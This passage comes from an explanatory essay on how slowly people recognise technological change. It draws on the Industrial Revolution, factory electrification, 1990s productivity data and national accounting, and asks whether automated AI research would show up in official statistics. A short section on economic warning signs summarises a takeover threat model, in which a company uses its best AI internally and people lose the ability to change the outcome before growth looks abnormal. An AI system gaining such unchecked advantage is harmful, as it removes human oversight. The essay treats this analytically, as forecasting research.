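| Patrick Colquhoun, magistrate (1814) | Trade and tax figures | About 1784 | Machinery, capital and skill |
| Robert Owen, cotton manufacturer (1815) | The 1811 census and his own mills | 1775–1785 | Cotton machinery |
| Thomas Carlyle, essayist (1829) | General impressions | No date | Machines and a mechanical way of thinking |
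| Thomas Macaulay, politician (1830) | Figures on poor relief and deaths | No date | The people's own prudence and energy |
| Charles Babbage, mathematician (1832) | Ten years of factory visits | No date | Machinery and division of labour |
| Andrew Ure, chemist (1835) | A tour of the factory districts | About 1775 | Automatic machinery |
| Friedrich Engels, socialist (1845) | Nearly two years in Manchester and official reports | After 1750 | Steam engines and cotton machinery |

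The four writers who dated the change did so decades before Toynbee gave his lectures, and their dates were close to those in modern textbooks. Colquhoun, who had studied the cotton industry as it took off in the 1780s, looked back in 1814 on "the last thirty years" with "wonder and astonishment". Ure wrote that when the first water-powered cotton mill opened at Cromford in Derbyshire, "mankind were little aware of the mighty revolution" it would bring. He could write this only with hindsight, which makes it an example of what Danto called a narrative sentence.

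People at the time had more trouble measuring the change. Owen used the 1811 census to show that 1.1 million families in Britain lived mainly by trade and manufacturing, compared with 0.9 million by farming. This was good evidence that Britain was no longer mainly agricultural, but it did not show how fast the country was changing. Babbage published tables of falling hardware prices, which were more systematic than Smith's remark about watches but still covered only certain goods. Colquhoun estimated national income at about £430 million. Gregory King had estimated it for the 1690s, but they used different methods and prices had changed in between, so the growth rate was hard to work out.

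Most of the seven credited machinery, especially in cotton, where change was easiest to see. Other people at the time gave much of the credit to Britain's many skilled craftsmen, as Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda report in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*. None of the seven gave as their main explanation that coal had freed the economy from the limits of land. Historians still argue about the causes, so disagreement at the time is not surprising.

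By the 1830s most people accepted that industry had changed the country, but they disagreed bitterly about whether it had done any good. Ure and Engels both knew the Lancashire cotton mills, but Ure thought the workers were well off, while Engels thought the mills were ruining them. In a reply to the poet Robert Southey, who believed that manufacturing had made the poor worse off, Macaulay predicted that by 1930 Britain and Ireland would hold fifty million people, better fed, clothed and housed. He added that "many people would think us insane" for saying so. The population was about 49 million in 1931.

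### Two million diplomatic cables

Macaulay is easy to pick out now because he turned out to be right. A fairer test would be to take everything people thought important at the time and check how much of it mattered later.

Risi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting history*, tried this with 1,952,029 cables sent between the US State Department and its embassies from 1973 to 1979. Decades later, the department's historians chose 1,723 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, for the official record of US foreign policy. The diplomats had not rated the cables for importance, so the researchers inferred their judgments from 22 kinds of label, such as how secret a cable was and whether the president or secretary of state needed to see it. They weighted the labels by hand and added them up to get a score for each cable.

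The score was good at telling historic cables from others when there were equal numbers of each, but it did much worse on the full collection. Among the roughly 320,000 cables of 1979, it marked 770 as historic. The historians had chosen only 17 of these, and the score missed another 151 that they had chosen. A cable marked as historic was still about 40 times as likely as an average one to be included in the record.

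Risi and colleagues then built a stand-in for Danto's Ideal Chronicler. They trained a machine learning model on the text and labels of the cables from 1973 to 1978, together with the historians' choices, and tested it on the cables from 1979. It marked 200 cables, including 27 of the 168 that the historians chose. Another 83 were arguably near misses because they were about the same subjects as the correct ones. The model gave one of its lowest scores to a routine message about a policy against hiring gay people, which historians now see as part of the history of gay rights.

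The researchers concluded that Danto was largely right. The rarity of historic cables also explains much of the result. Suppose a very good reader recognizes 90 percent of historic cables and wrongly marks only 1 percent of the rest. Out of 100,000 cables, about 88 are historic, and the reader marks 79 of these along with nearly 1,000 others. More than nine in ten of the marked cables are therefore false alarms.

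The study has limits even as evidence about diplomacy. Labels for secrecy and urgency show how staff should handle a cable, which is not the same as how historic its author thought it was. The historians also had no reason to include every important cable on the same subject.

The study is weaker evidence about technology. The diplomats who labeled messages had to pick out a few from an enormous number, mostly about separate events. Someone who wanted to follow the cotton industry in 1800 already knew what to watch. People who monitor the automation of AI research also know what to look for, and their main difficulty is measuring its speed. The study is more relevant to AI researchers who have to guess which of the thousands of new papers and experiments each year will matter.

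## Why electrification took decades to raise productivity

American manufacturers could buy electric power from 1882, but productivity in their factories did not start growing rapidly until the 1920s. By then, people had official statistics on output and working hours, which Adam Smith had lacked, so they were better able to recognize the change.

Economists became interested in this long wait because of computers. In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow reviewed a book by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman, who believed that programmable machines had revolutionized manufacturing but said they did not need to show a break in productivity growth. In his review, *We'd Better Watch Out*, Solow called this a cop-out. "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," he wrote. He pointed out that productivity growth had slowed everywhere, even in Japan, although everyone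 felt they had lived through a technological revolution.

The economic historian Paul David answered him in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A dynamo is an electric generator, and David used the word to mean electric power in general. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes his observation that 1900 came about as long after Edison's first power stations as 1990 did after the first microprocessors. In 1900 electricity lit only 3 percent of American homes and drove less than 5 percent of factory machinery. A sceptic that year who expected electricity's effects to stay small because they had been small so far would have been wrong.

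### From shafts to motors

In a typical factory of 1880, a single steam engine or water wheel turned shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Devine explains in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) that all the shafts turned all day, even when only a few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, work could stop in a whole room.

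Manufacturers electrified in three steps. At first they replaced the steam engine with a large motor and left everything else as it was. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one such motor drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s some owners began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. They could then stop one group while the others kept running, and typically used 20 to 25 percent less coal. Finally, manufacturers gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement engineers called unit drive.

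Unit drive let owners arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft. Overhead cranes could move materials through the space that belts had filled. Roofs no longer had to hold up heavy shafting, so new factories could be lighter and cheaper, and often had only one storey.

These changes mattered far more than the savings in power. Devine estimated that driving the machines made up less than 10 percent of production costs, and probably closer to 5 percent, so even free power would have saved no more than that. But in 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker, summarizing reports from manufacturers, said that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers. Crocker's sources were early enthusiasts, so their results were probably better than average.

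The figures below show how slowly electric motors spread. The shares are Devine's, and the horsepower comes from Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing*.

| Year | Electric share of capacity for driving factory machinery | Electric motors in factories, million horsepower |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 0.5 |
| 1909 | 25% | 4.6 |
| 1919 | 53% | 15.6 |
| 1929 | 78% | 33.8 |

### Why owners waited

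Engineers knew about the gains by 1901, but most owners took another twenty years to pursue them. David's main explanation was that their old factories still worked. An owner building a new factory could plan it around electric motors, but one with a sound steam-powered mill would have had to write it off early.

Unit drive was also expensive at first. A motor for a group of machines only had to meet their average demand, but a machine with its own motor needed one strong enough for its heaviest work. Unit drive took five to seven times as much motor capacity in total. Most machine tools in 1901 had no place to attach a motor, and manufacturers were still redesigning them in the 1920s.

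Electricity was also slow to become cheap. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that its real price fell by only 1.3 percent a year between 1892 and 1902, but by 10 percent a year between 1912 and 1920. In 1909 factories still generated the electricity for most of their motors, but by 1919 most motors ran on power from utilities, which small firms could also afford.

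Architects and engineers then had to work out the details for each kind of factory. As late as 1926, an engineer at General Electric wrote that it was hard to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all the operating conditions.

A new method can also spread for years before it adds much to productivity growth. David showed algebraically that a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on growth only after it has passed the halfway mark. Suppose a new method needs 30 percent fewer inputs for the same output, and its share of production, x, follows the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve. The average amount of input per unit of output is then 1 − 0.3x, and productivity growth is proportional to

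x(1 − x) / (1 − 0.3x).

Productivity growth from the new method peaks when x is about 54 percent. When x is 5 percent, as with electric motors in 1899, that growth is only about a sixth of its peak rate.

### The surge of the 1920s

American factories became more than half electrified around 1919, and their productivity then grew much faster. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew 0.2 percent a year from 1909 to 1919 and 5.3 percent a year from 1919 to 1929, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003). In the second decade, output rose by 64 percent while hours worked fell by 5 percent.

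Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. This suggests a common cause, since separate inventions in a few industries would have left most of the others unchanged. Factories also began to produce more per dollar of capital after decades of decline, and they gained most where electrification had gone furthest. Both facts fit David's account, because unit drive saved on buildings and shafting and kept machines running more of the time.

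But other things changed alongside electrification. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year moved to the United States, until the war and then new laws stopped most of them. Industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Employers therefore had more reason to save labour, and they began to choose workers more carefully and keep them longer. High schools were producing many more graduates, who could follow written instructions and learn new routines. Henry Ford's assembly line was also spreading. Ford's own plant used electric motors, but the idea of moving the work past the worker did not come from electricity.

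David and Wright accept all this, and attribute the surge to electrification and the new labour market together, without estimating each one's share. Other countries offer a partial test. In British manufacturing, productivity growth rose from 0.6 percent a year before the First World War to 1.9 percent between 1924 and 1937. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and productivity grew faster after 1929 than before. In Japan, growth rose from 2.2 percent a year to 4.3 percent in the 1920s, then fell to 2.2 percent again.

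By the end of the 1930s, British factories were about as electrified as American ones, yet their productivity surge had been less than half as fast. Electrification therefore helps explain when productivity growth sped up, but not by how much. War may have exaggerated the American jump by delaying investment that firms then made all at once.

### What people saw at the time

Some people recognized the productivity surge while it was going on. In 1926 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics began publishing indexes of output per hour in individual industries, starting with steel, cars, shoes and paper. The indexes showed large gains in car making and small ones in shoes. In 1929 a committee chaired by Herbert Hoover published *Recent Economic Changes in the United States*, which concluded that the main change was an acceleration of developments already under way. If the surge began in 1919, the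 recognition lag was between seven and ten years, compared with an implementation lag of about forty years.

Contemporaries noticed the surge, but measuring it across the whole economy took longer. John Kendrick did so in a 1961 study, whose introduction described "a distinct change in trend" after the First World War. Even so, David and Wright complained in 2003 that economists and historians had largely overlooked the surge.

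The cause was even harder to establish, partly because official statistics counted the horsepower of electric motors but not how many factories had changed their layout or given each machine its own motor (unit drive). Devine had to work out when unit drive spread from engineers' debates, changes in machine tools and the growth of the utilities. Figures on how much code AI writes similarly don't show whether a company has reorganised its research.

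No one in 1929 could tell how much of the surge would last, either. Productivity growth in American manufacturing fell to just under 2 percent a year between 1929 and 1937. That was well above the rate before 1919, so the trend had changed, but by much less than the 1920s figures alone would suggest.

### Different technologies, different lags

Steam took about twice as long as electricity to make a large difference to productivity. It contributed very little to British growth before 1830. Crafts's working paper *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003) finds that steam engines and railways together added 0.20 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1830 and 1850, a peak of 0.38 points between 1850 and 1870, and 0.21 points after that. The working paper gives a lag of about 80 years before the major effect, while the published version (2004) places the peak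 about a hundred years after Watt's steam engine.

Electricity was slow to raise productivity because factory owners had trouble using it well, but steam was slow because Watt's engine itself was not yet good enough for many purposes. It burned about 12.5 pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour, while high-pressure engines needed only about 5 pounds by the mid-nineteenth century, once engineers could build strong enough boilers. In a typical Lancashire textile mill, a horsepower of steam cost £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, so owners who kept their water wheels in 1820 were often making a sensible choice. The cost fell to £13 in 1850 and £8 in 1870.

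Computers seem to have raised productivity faster than either. Crafts uses estimates by the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, in which information technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to the growth of American output per hour between 1974 and 1990. That is well above steam's largest contribution. Part of the gap comes from the way American statisticians adjusted computer prices for quality, but less than 0.2 points by Crafts's rough estimate.

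Output per hour grew by only 1.36 percent a year in that period, so on these figures computers were already providing half of the growth when Solow wrote his review. Their contribution was hard to see in the total because growth from other sources had slowed. Crafts suggests the true paradox may be that people expected so much of computers so soon. Similarly, AI could speed up a company's AI research while another source of progress, such as easy ideas, was running out, and the overall pace would hardly change.

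### Investment that looks like waste

In David's account, productivity really did rise late. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) add in *The Productivity J-Curve* that a new technology can make productivity look worse than it is at first and better than it is later. Firms adopting one spend time training people and redesigning their work. This creates lasting value, but national accounts mostly treat it as a cost.

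A hypothetical factory has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and work out how to use a new technology. That work is worth the ten units a year they would otherwise have made. In the third year, all ten return to making goods, and the factory produces more than before.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning the factory | Goods produced | Goods plus the value of the redesign |
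|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 108 | 108 |

A statistician who counts only goods sees productivity fall by 10 percent in the first year and jump by 20 percent in the third. If the statistician also counts the redesign as output, productivity never falls and ends up 8 percent higher. But that figure overstates the gain, because the factory now uses an asset that cost 20 units to create. If the owner needs a return of 15 percent a year on it, three of the eight extra units go toward that return, and total factor productivity has risen by only about 5 percent. The error in measured productivity first dips below zero and then climbs above it, roughly in the shape of a J. It disappears once firms invest at a steady rate, even if they continue to redesign their work.

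Since no one records most of this investment directly, Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from share prices. If a firm buys $1 million of computers and its market value rises by $3 million, they treat the difference as a sign of hidden assets such as trained staff and better procedures. After making this adjustment for computer hardware and software, they find that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figures showed. In 2018 they found only a small effect from AI, though it was growing. The method depends on investors valuing firms correctly, but share prices also rise when investors are too optimistic about a new technology, and economists most want to use the method at such times.

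### How far computers resemble dynamos

The economist Jack Triplett objected that computers had become cheaper far more quickly than electricity ever did, so the history of one was a poor guide to the other. David replied that users don't buy raw processing speed. New software used much of the extra power and took time to learn. Sichel estimated that the real price of computer services fell by 7.9 percent a year between 1987 and 1993, not much faster than electricity's average of 7.0 percent between 1899 and 1948.

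David also compared how fast the two technologies spread. Factory motors' share of all the power driving machinery grew by 26.2 percent a year from 1899 to 1914. Computers' share of the services from all business equipment grew by 26.4 percent a year from 1979 to 1997. However, the two shares measure different things, and David's computer data ended in 1992, so he extrapolated the later figures. He warned that such matches are more likely to be coincidences than signs of an identical process.

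David's stronger point was that many companies in the 1980s adopted personal computers without reorganising work around them. They used the computers as terminals for an existing mainframe, much as factory owners had added motors to their old shafts. The computers also created new chores, such as formatting, file storage and user support, which took up some of the time they saved.

David concluded from the history of electricity only that it was too early in 1990 to give up on computers, not that a surge in productivity had to follow or when it would come. He thought that enthusiasts often see a distant future clearly but overlook the obstacles just ahead, a fault he called "technological presbyopia". When the benefits don't arrive on time, other people decide that the technology was hype.

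### AI companies as their own customers

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor used David's account to argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. New AI methods may appear quickly, but people have to turn them into useful products, and organisations have to learn to use those products. This takes especially long where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They also argued that the outside world limits AI development itself, because some abilities improve only through use in real conditions. Makers of self-driving cars, for instance, had to expand slowly to keep people safe while they collected experience.

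Others reply that an AI company's first important customers are its own researchers. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published the same month, a company uses its best models for AI research before it releases them. Most of the delays that held back factory owners would then be short or absent. The company has no old building to write off and can give a new model to its whole staff in a day. The people who have to learn the tool are among those who understand it best. Claude came to write most of Anthropic's code in little more than a year, while electric motors took thirty years to go from under 5 percent of factory power to 78 percent.

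The immediate gain from AI is also larger than most factories got from electricity. Without a new layout, cheaper power could save a factory only 5 to 10 percent of its costs. Instant coding would double the speed of researchers who spend half their time on code, even if their lab kept its existing way of working.

Some delays remain, such as the time people need to review the extra code. Companies may need to change who checks results, how they choose experiments and how many they run at once. They also need more computing power, and building a data centre takes much longer than installing a model. The first gains could arrive within months and larger ones only after years of reorganisation, so early measurements may be a poor guide to the eventual effect.

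The two positions are compatible for most of the economy, since hospitals and courts could adopt AI slowly while AI companies adopt it immediately. The positions conflict over whether AI research can speed up much without experience from outside. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by October 2026, which counts against a lag of decades in AI research. However, the estimate covers only one company and does not show how much of the speed-up came from AI.

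An AI company could also have its own J-curve. Suppose a tenth of its researchers spend six months building tools that let AI agents run experiments. Its models may improve a little more slowly during those months, then unusually fast once everyone returns to research with the new tools. An observer might conclude from the first period alone that AI was not helping at all, and would overestimate the lasting speed-up by comparing only the two periods.

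## Why official statistics come late and may miss faster research

Americans in the 1920s waited up to ten years for good evidence of a productivity surge. The US government now publishes a figure for output per hour about five weeks after each quarter ends, but this first figure can be revised for years. National accounts also value most research at what it cost, so a large speed-up in research might not appear in them.

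### From first estimate to benchmark revision

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimates real output by adding up spending and adjusting it for price changes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates hours worked, mostly from surveys of employers, and divides output by hours to get labor productivity. On 29 October, the BEA published its first output estimate for the third quarter of 2026, which showed growth at an annual rate of 3.4 percent, as Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. A week later the BLS put productivity growth at 3.6 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

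Much of the data for a quarter, especially for services, arrives after the first estimate, so the BEA fills the gaps by extrapolating. It publishes two more estimates over the next two months. Every year it revises roughly the last three years of data, and about every five years it does a comprehensive, or "benchmark", revision, in which it may also change its definitions.

Expressing quarterly growth as an annual rate magnifies small errors. An annual rate of 3.6 percent means output per hour rose by about 0.9 percent in three months. If the BEA had overestimated the quarter's output by a quarter of one percent, the annual rate would be one percentage point too high. Errors of that size are common. Anderson and Kliesen (2005), in *Productivity Measurement and Monetary Policymaking During the 1990s*, compared first estimates of quarterly productivity growth from 1985 onward with later ones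 and found that the estimates changed by about 1.8 points on average, up or down.

Recent productivity figures have also been delayed and revised. A 43-day government shutdown delayed the estimate for the third quarter of 2025 by two months, according to The Productivity Institute. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated growth of 4.9 percent, then raised it to 5.2 percent in March 2026 because people had worked fewer hours than it first thought. Two estimates for the fourth quarter, 2.8 percent and 1.8 percent, differed because measured output changed.

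Figures on research spending take longer because they come mainly from surveys that the National Science Foundation conducts once a year. *Measuring R&D in the National Economic Accounting System* (Crawford, Lee and colleagues, 2014) appeared in November of that year, but its figures for business research ended in 2012. The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes quarterly estimates of research investment, but it has to interpolate them from the annual ones. For universities and government, it assumes that spending follows no quarterly pattern.

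### Greenspan's doubts

Revisions mattered most in the 1990s, when American productivity growth sped up after two slow decades. In early 1996 the president's Council of Economic Advisers expected output per hour to grow by 1.2 percent a year until 2002, slightly below the average since 1973. New data seemed to support this forecast. The first figures showed annual productivity growth falling from 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 1995 to 0.4 percent a year later. Revised figures show it rising from 1.6 to 2.5 percent over the same period, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026).

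Alan Greenspan, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, did not believe the early productivity figures. Companies were ordering a lot of high-tech equipment and told him it was changing how they worked. Profits and hourly pay were rising while prices stayed under control, which is hard to explain unless workers are producing more per hour. The official data also implied that productivity in services had not risen in twenty years. Greenspan told colleagues in December 1995 that "the data are lousy" and added that it would take five to ten years to be sure of his own explanation.

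In 1996 Greenspan asked the Federal Reserve's economists to check the official productivity figures, and their study supported the figures. He still persuaded the committee that sets interest rates to hold its main rate at 5.25 percent that year, although a substantial minority wanted to raise it to prevent inflation. Inflation stayed low. Anderson and Kliesen show that the published data for 1995 and 1996 contained no sign of faster productivity growth until the third quarter of 1997, and no clear evidence of it until the middle of 1998.

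The table below shows how the record changed. Each row gives productivity growth for 1994 to 1998, in percent, as published on that row's date. The figures come from *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004). The last column gives the average long-run forecast from a regular survey of professional forecasters.

| Published | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | Long-run forecast |
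|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1997 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | – | – | 1.4 |
| Early 1998 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | – | 1.5 |
| Early 1999 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Early 2000 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Early 2004 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Some of the increase came from a change of definition. Until 1999, the BEA treated software that a business bought as an expense used up in production, like electricity. In that year's benchmark revision, it began to count software as investment, so the purchases became part of output. This and other changes of method added about 0.4 points a year to output growth in 1987–1994, but only 0.2 points in 1995–1998. They therefore raised growth in both periods but made the acceleration slightly smaller. The acceleration came from better data, most visibly for 1996.

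Greenspan's success is weaker evidence for trusting informed hunches than it looks. In 1983, members of the same committee also thought new technology was raising productivity faster than their staff believed. One of them, Frank Morris, thought the staff's 1 percent estimate was a full point too low. A staff economist recalled in 1992 that those hopes had ended in disappointment. Greenspan called the weak productivity figures for early 1993 not credible, yet by 2004 the estimate of productivity growth for all of 1993 was still only 0.5 percent.

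People also disagree about how much the productivity figures mattered to the decision on interest rates. A critic in The American Prospect points out that if official statistics understated productivity growth, they understated economic growth by as much. The critic thinks the real disagreement was about how far unemployment could fall before inflation rose.

Economists then had to find the cause. Two well-known studies attributed about three-fifths of the acceleration to firms giving workers more equipment, mostly computers and related technology, and much of the rest to faster progress in making chips, inferred from falling chip prices. But Anderson and Kliesen note that prices seemed to fall especially fast in early 1997 partly because the BLS had begun to use prices from catalogues and trade publications. A new way of collecting prices could therefore be mistaken for faster technological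 progress.

### Five years to change a forecast

Most forecasters waited for the official statistics to change. Edge and colleagues collected the long-run forecasts that economists published at the time. Economists now date the acceleration in productivity to about 1995, but the forecasts hardly moved until 1999, then jumped in 2000. *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2011) describes the same delay among private forecasters. The boom was nearly over by then, though the faster productivity growth continued after the 2001 recession.

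The productivity slowdown of the 1970s took about as long to recognize. In 1970, the Council of Economic Advisers estimated long-run productivity growth at 2.8 percent. It lowered this estimate to 2.4 percent in 1974, 2.1 percent in 1977 and 1.5 percent in 1979. Data revisions also made the slowdown harder to follow. Growth for 1973 was first estimated at about 3 percent, then revised to a much lower figure, and by 2005 the estimate was higher than the original.

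If forecasters were as slow today, they would not fully accept a trend break that began in 2026 until around 2031. Better data might not help them much. Edge and colleagues found that the forecasts were closely matched by a simple rule, which each year moves the estimate of long-run growth about one-ninth of the way toward the latest growth rate. They then applied the rule to the revised data, which nobody had at the time. The estimate no longer dipped in 1997 and jumped in 2000, but it rose by only 0.3 percentage points between 1995 and 2001. Most of the delay came from how slowly the rule adjusts, and forecasters had reason to adjust slowly because productivity growth varies so much from year to year.

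### Research valued at cost

Revisions can correct missing or faulty data, but they do not correct the way national accounts value research. The Bureau of Economic Analysis has counted research and development as investment since 2013. When one company buys research from another, the bureau uses the price paid. But companies do much of their research for themselves, and that research has no price. Ideally, the bureau would value it by the future income it will bring. Nobody can observe that income in advance, so the bureau adds up what the research cost, whether or not the project succeeded.

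Much of an AI company's research is software development. To avoid counting this work twice, the BEA records it as software investment, not as research. Software that a company develops for its own use has no market price either, so the bureau usually values it at cost.

Suppose a lab spends $100 million a year and makes 100 useful findings. The next year, it uses AI to make 200 equally useful findings on the same budget. Its research output in dollars is $100 million in both years. Its real output could still double if the price index fell by half to reflect the lower cost per finding. The table applies several price indexes to this lab, including three averages from earlier periods.

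| Price index | Change in price over a year | Change in the lab's real research output |
|---|---|---|
| Official research index, 2025 | +3.7% | −3.5% |
| Research costs alone, 1998–2007 average | +2.7% | −2.6% |
| Research costs adjusted for economy-wide productivity, 1998–2007 average | +1.2% | −1.2% |
| Estimate for British research, 1981–2005 average | −7.5% | +8.1% |
| Cost per finding at this lab | −50% | +100% |

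The 2025 figure comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* data. By that index, a lab that doubled its findings on a fixed budget would appear to do less research than before.

The two averages for 1998–2007 come from *Industry-level Output Price Indexes for R&D* (Robbins, Belay and colleagues, 2012), a paper by BEA economists. They saw that using costs alone leaves out any improvement in researchers' productivity, so they proposed subtracting a measure of productivity growth from the growth in costs. Because they had little evidence on how fast research productivity was growing, they used total factor productivity for almost the whole business economy.

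This adjustment is reasonable for ordinary times, but it does little to reveal a sudden speed-up in one field. If AI research became twice as productive, the adjustment would change only to the extent that productivity also rose in the wider economy, so it would show no sign of that wider rise until the rise had begun.

For the British estimate, Carol Corrado, Peter Goodridge and Jonathan Haskel tried to measure research productivity more directly. They compared industries that do a lot of research with industries that do little, and inferred research productivity from the difference in their productivity growth. This method also depends on effects that appear after the research. Counting findings would be faster, but patents differ enormously in value, and so would AI experiments.

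Statisticians normally leave government, households and charities out of productivity figures because they measure much of those sectors' output by its inputs, a method that makes measured productivity growth zero. In 1986 Wayne Angell, a governor of the Federal Reserve, complained that statisticians assumed zero productivity growth in services, "and lo and behold it is". A colleague replied that the statisticians had a little more information than that. Angell's complaint would be much more accurate for research that a company does for itself.

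The lab's extra findings affect national output once they lead to products that people buy, so output is a lagging indicator of research speed. The lag may be only months for the AI company but much longer for its customers, whose productivity may even seem to fall at first, as in the J-curve.

### The economy as an alarm

Some people nevertheless expect to see clear signs in the economy well before AI transforms the world. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent, closer to the recent rate, doubling takes 23 years. Christiano argued that slightly weaker AI systems would come before the most powerful ones and would already be extremely valuable to businesses.

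Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, disagreed in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He argued that the date that matters is when people lose the ability to change the outcome, and that this could happen while economic growth still looks normal. For example, a company could use its best systems mainly for its own research and gain a decisive lead before it sold much to anyone.

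The disagreement depends on how widely companies deploy AI before it becomes dangerous. If they sell each new model soon after training it, Christiano's warning could arrive in time. Research automation inside a few companies fits Kokotajlo's argument better, because those companies are a small part of the economy. Suppose their research made up 0.3 percent of national output and its real value doubled in a year. Even if statisticians measured this perfectly, it would add only 0.3 percentage points to that year's growth. Anderson and Kliesen found that revisions since 1994 had typically changed estimates of annual output growth by about 0.26 points, so the doubling could easily be mistaken for a statistical error. Christiano also meant his criterion to settle a debate about the speed of change, and nobody can confirm a four-year doubling until it is well under way.

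The economist William Nordhaus looked for earlier signs in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). He uses "economic singularity" to mean a point after which growth keeps accelerating because computing has become so cheap and useful. He reasoned that reaching this point depends on how easily computing can replace other inputs. If it replaces them easily, businesses spend a growing share of their money on computing as its price falls, and its rapid improvement drives more of the economy's growth. If it doesn't, the other inputs limit growth and computing's share of spending shrinks.

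Nordhaus tested for this by asking, among other things, whether productivity growth was accelerating and whether capital was receiving a rising share of income. Most tests came out negative, and the few positive trends were so slow that they pointed to a singularity about a century away. Unlike a count of output, his tests could show which way the economy was heading before growth became extraordinary. But they relied on long trends in the same national accounts, so they would not reveal that research had recently sped up inside a company.

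### What interest rates can reveal

Financial markets respond faster than official statistics because investors act on what they expect. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed watching long-term real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation. They relied on a standard formula:

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth.

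People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more interest. θ measures how strongly expected growth affects their willingness to save. If θ is 1 and expected growth rises from 2 to 10 percent a year, the real rate rises by 8 percentage points. People who think AI may kill everyone also have less reason to save, which counts as greater impatience in the formula. Real rates should therefore rise whether investors expect AI to bring prosperity or disaster. Because long-term rates were low in early 2023, Chow and colleagues concluded that markets did not expect either outcome in the coming decades.

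Critics replied that investors could be wrong about something unprecedented. Investors who expect rates to rise may also have to hold a losing bet for years, and their winnings would be useless after a catastrophe. These objections are weaker if other investors soon change their minds, since an early investor can then sell at a profit long before AI transforms anything. But Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) that long-term interest rates usually fell after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Investors may have found the new models less dramatic than they had feared or hoped.

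The interest rate on ten-year US government bonds later rose by about one percentage point in the year to October 2026, as Baker (2026) noted in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*. Most observers attributed the rise mainly to AI spending, but Baker was not convinced, because investors might instead have expected the Federal Reserve to keep short-term rates higher. The ten-year rate also includes expected inflation, so it can rise without the real rate rising. Even if AI was the cause, companies that borrow heavily for data centres can push up rates without investors expecting growth anywhere near 10 percent.

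Share prices suggested a fairly modest acceleration. The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, quoted an unnamed investor's estimate that the prices of major AI companies implied an extra 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year for the next five to ten years. That would be comparable to the acceleration of the late 1990s and would leave growth far below Christiano's 19 percent. All these prices reflect what investors believe, so they can show an acceleration inside a company only if investors have heard about it.

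### The figures for 2026

Productivity rose by 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The latest quarterly growth rate, for that third quarter, was higher at 3.6 percent, but in manufacturing it was only 0.3 percent.

Productivity had already been growing faster than in the 2010s, when it rose by 1.1 percent a year. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, calculated average growth of 2.7 percent a year from the beginning of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked the jump in late 2025 to heavy business investment in AI. The St. Louis Fed wrote in July 2026 that productivity seemed to have risen in occupations where AI use had spread, but that the effect on the whole economy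 was still unclear.

The timing makes it hard to credit AI with the entire improvement. Growth picked up at the beginning of 2023, only weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and some of that year's growth made up for a fall in 2022. Employ America's *Dream of the 90s* (2024) argued that the rebound had more in common with the 1990s boom than with a sudden effect of AI. This account fits the start of the rebound better than it fits 2026, by which time many more businesses were using AI.

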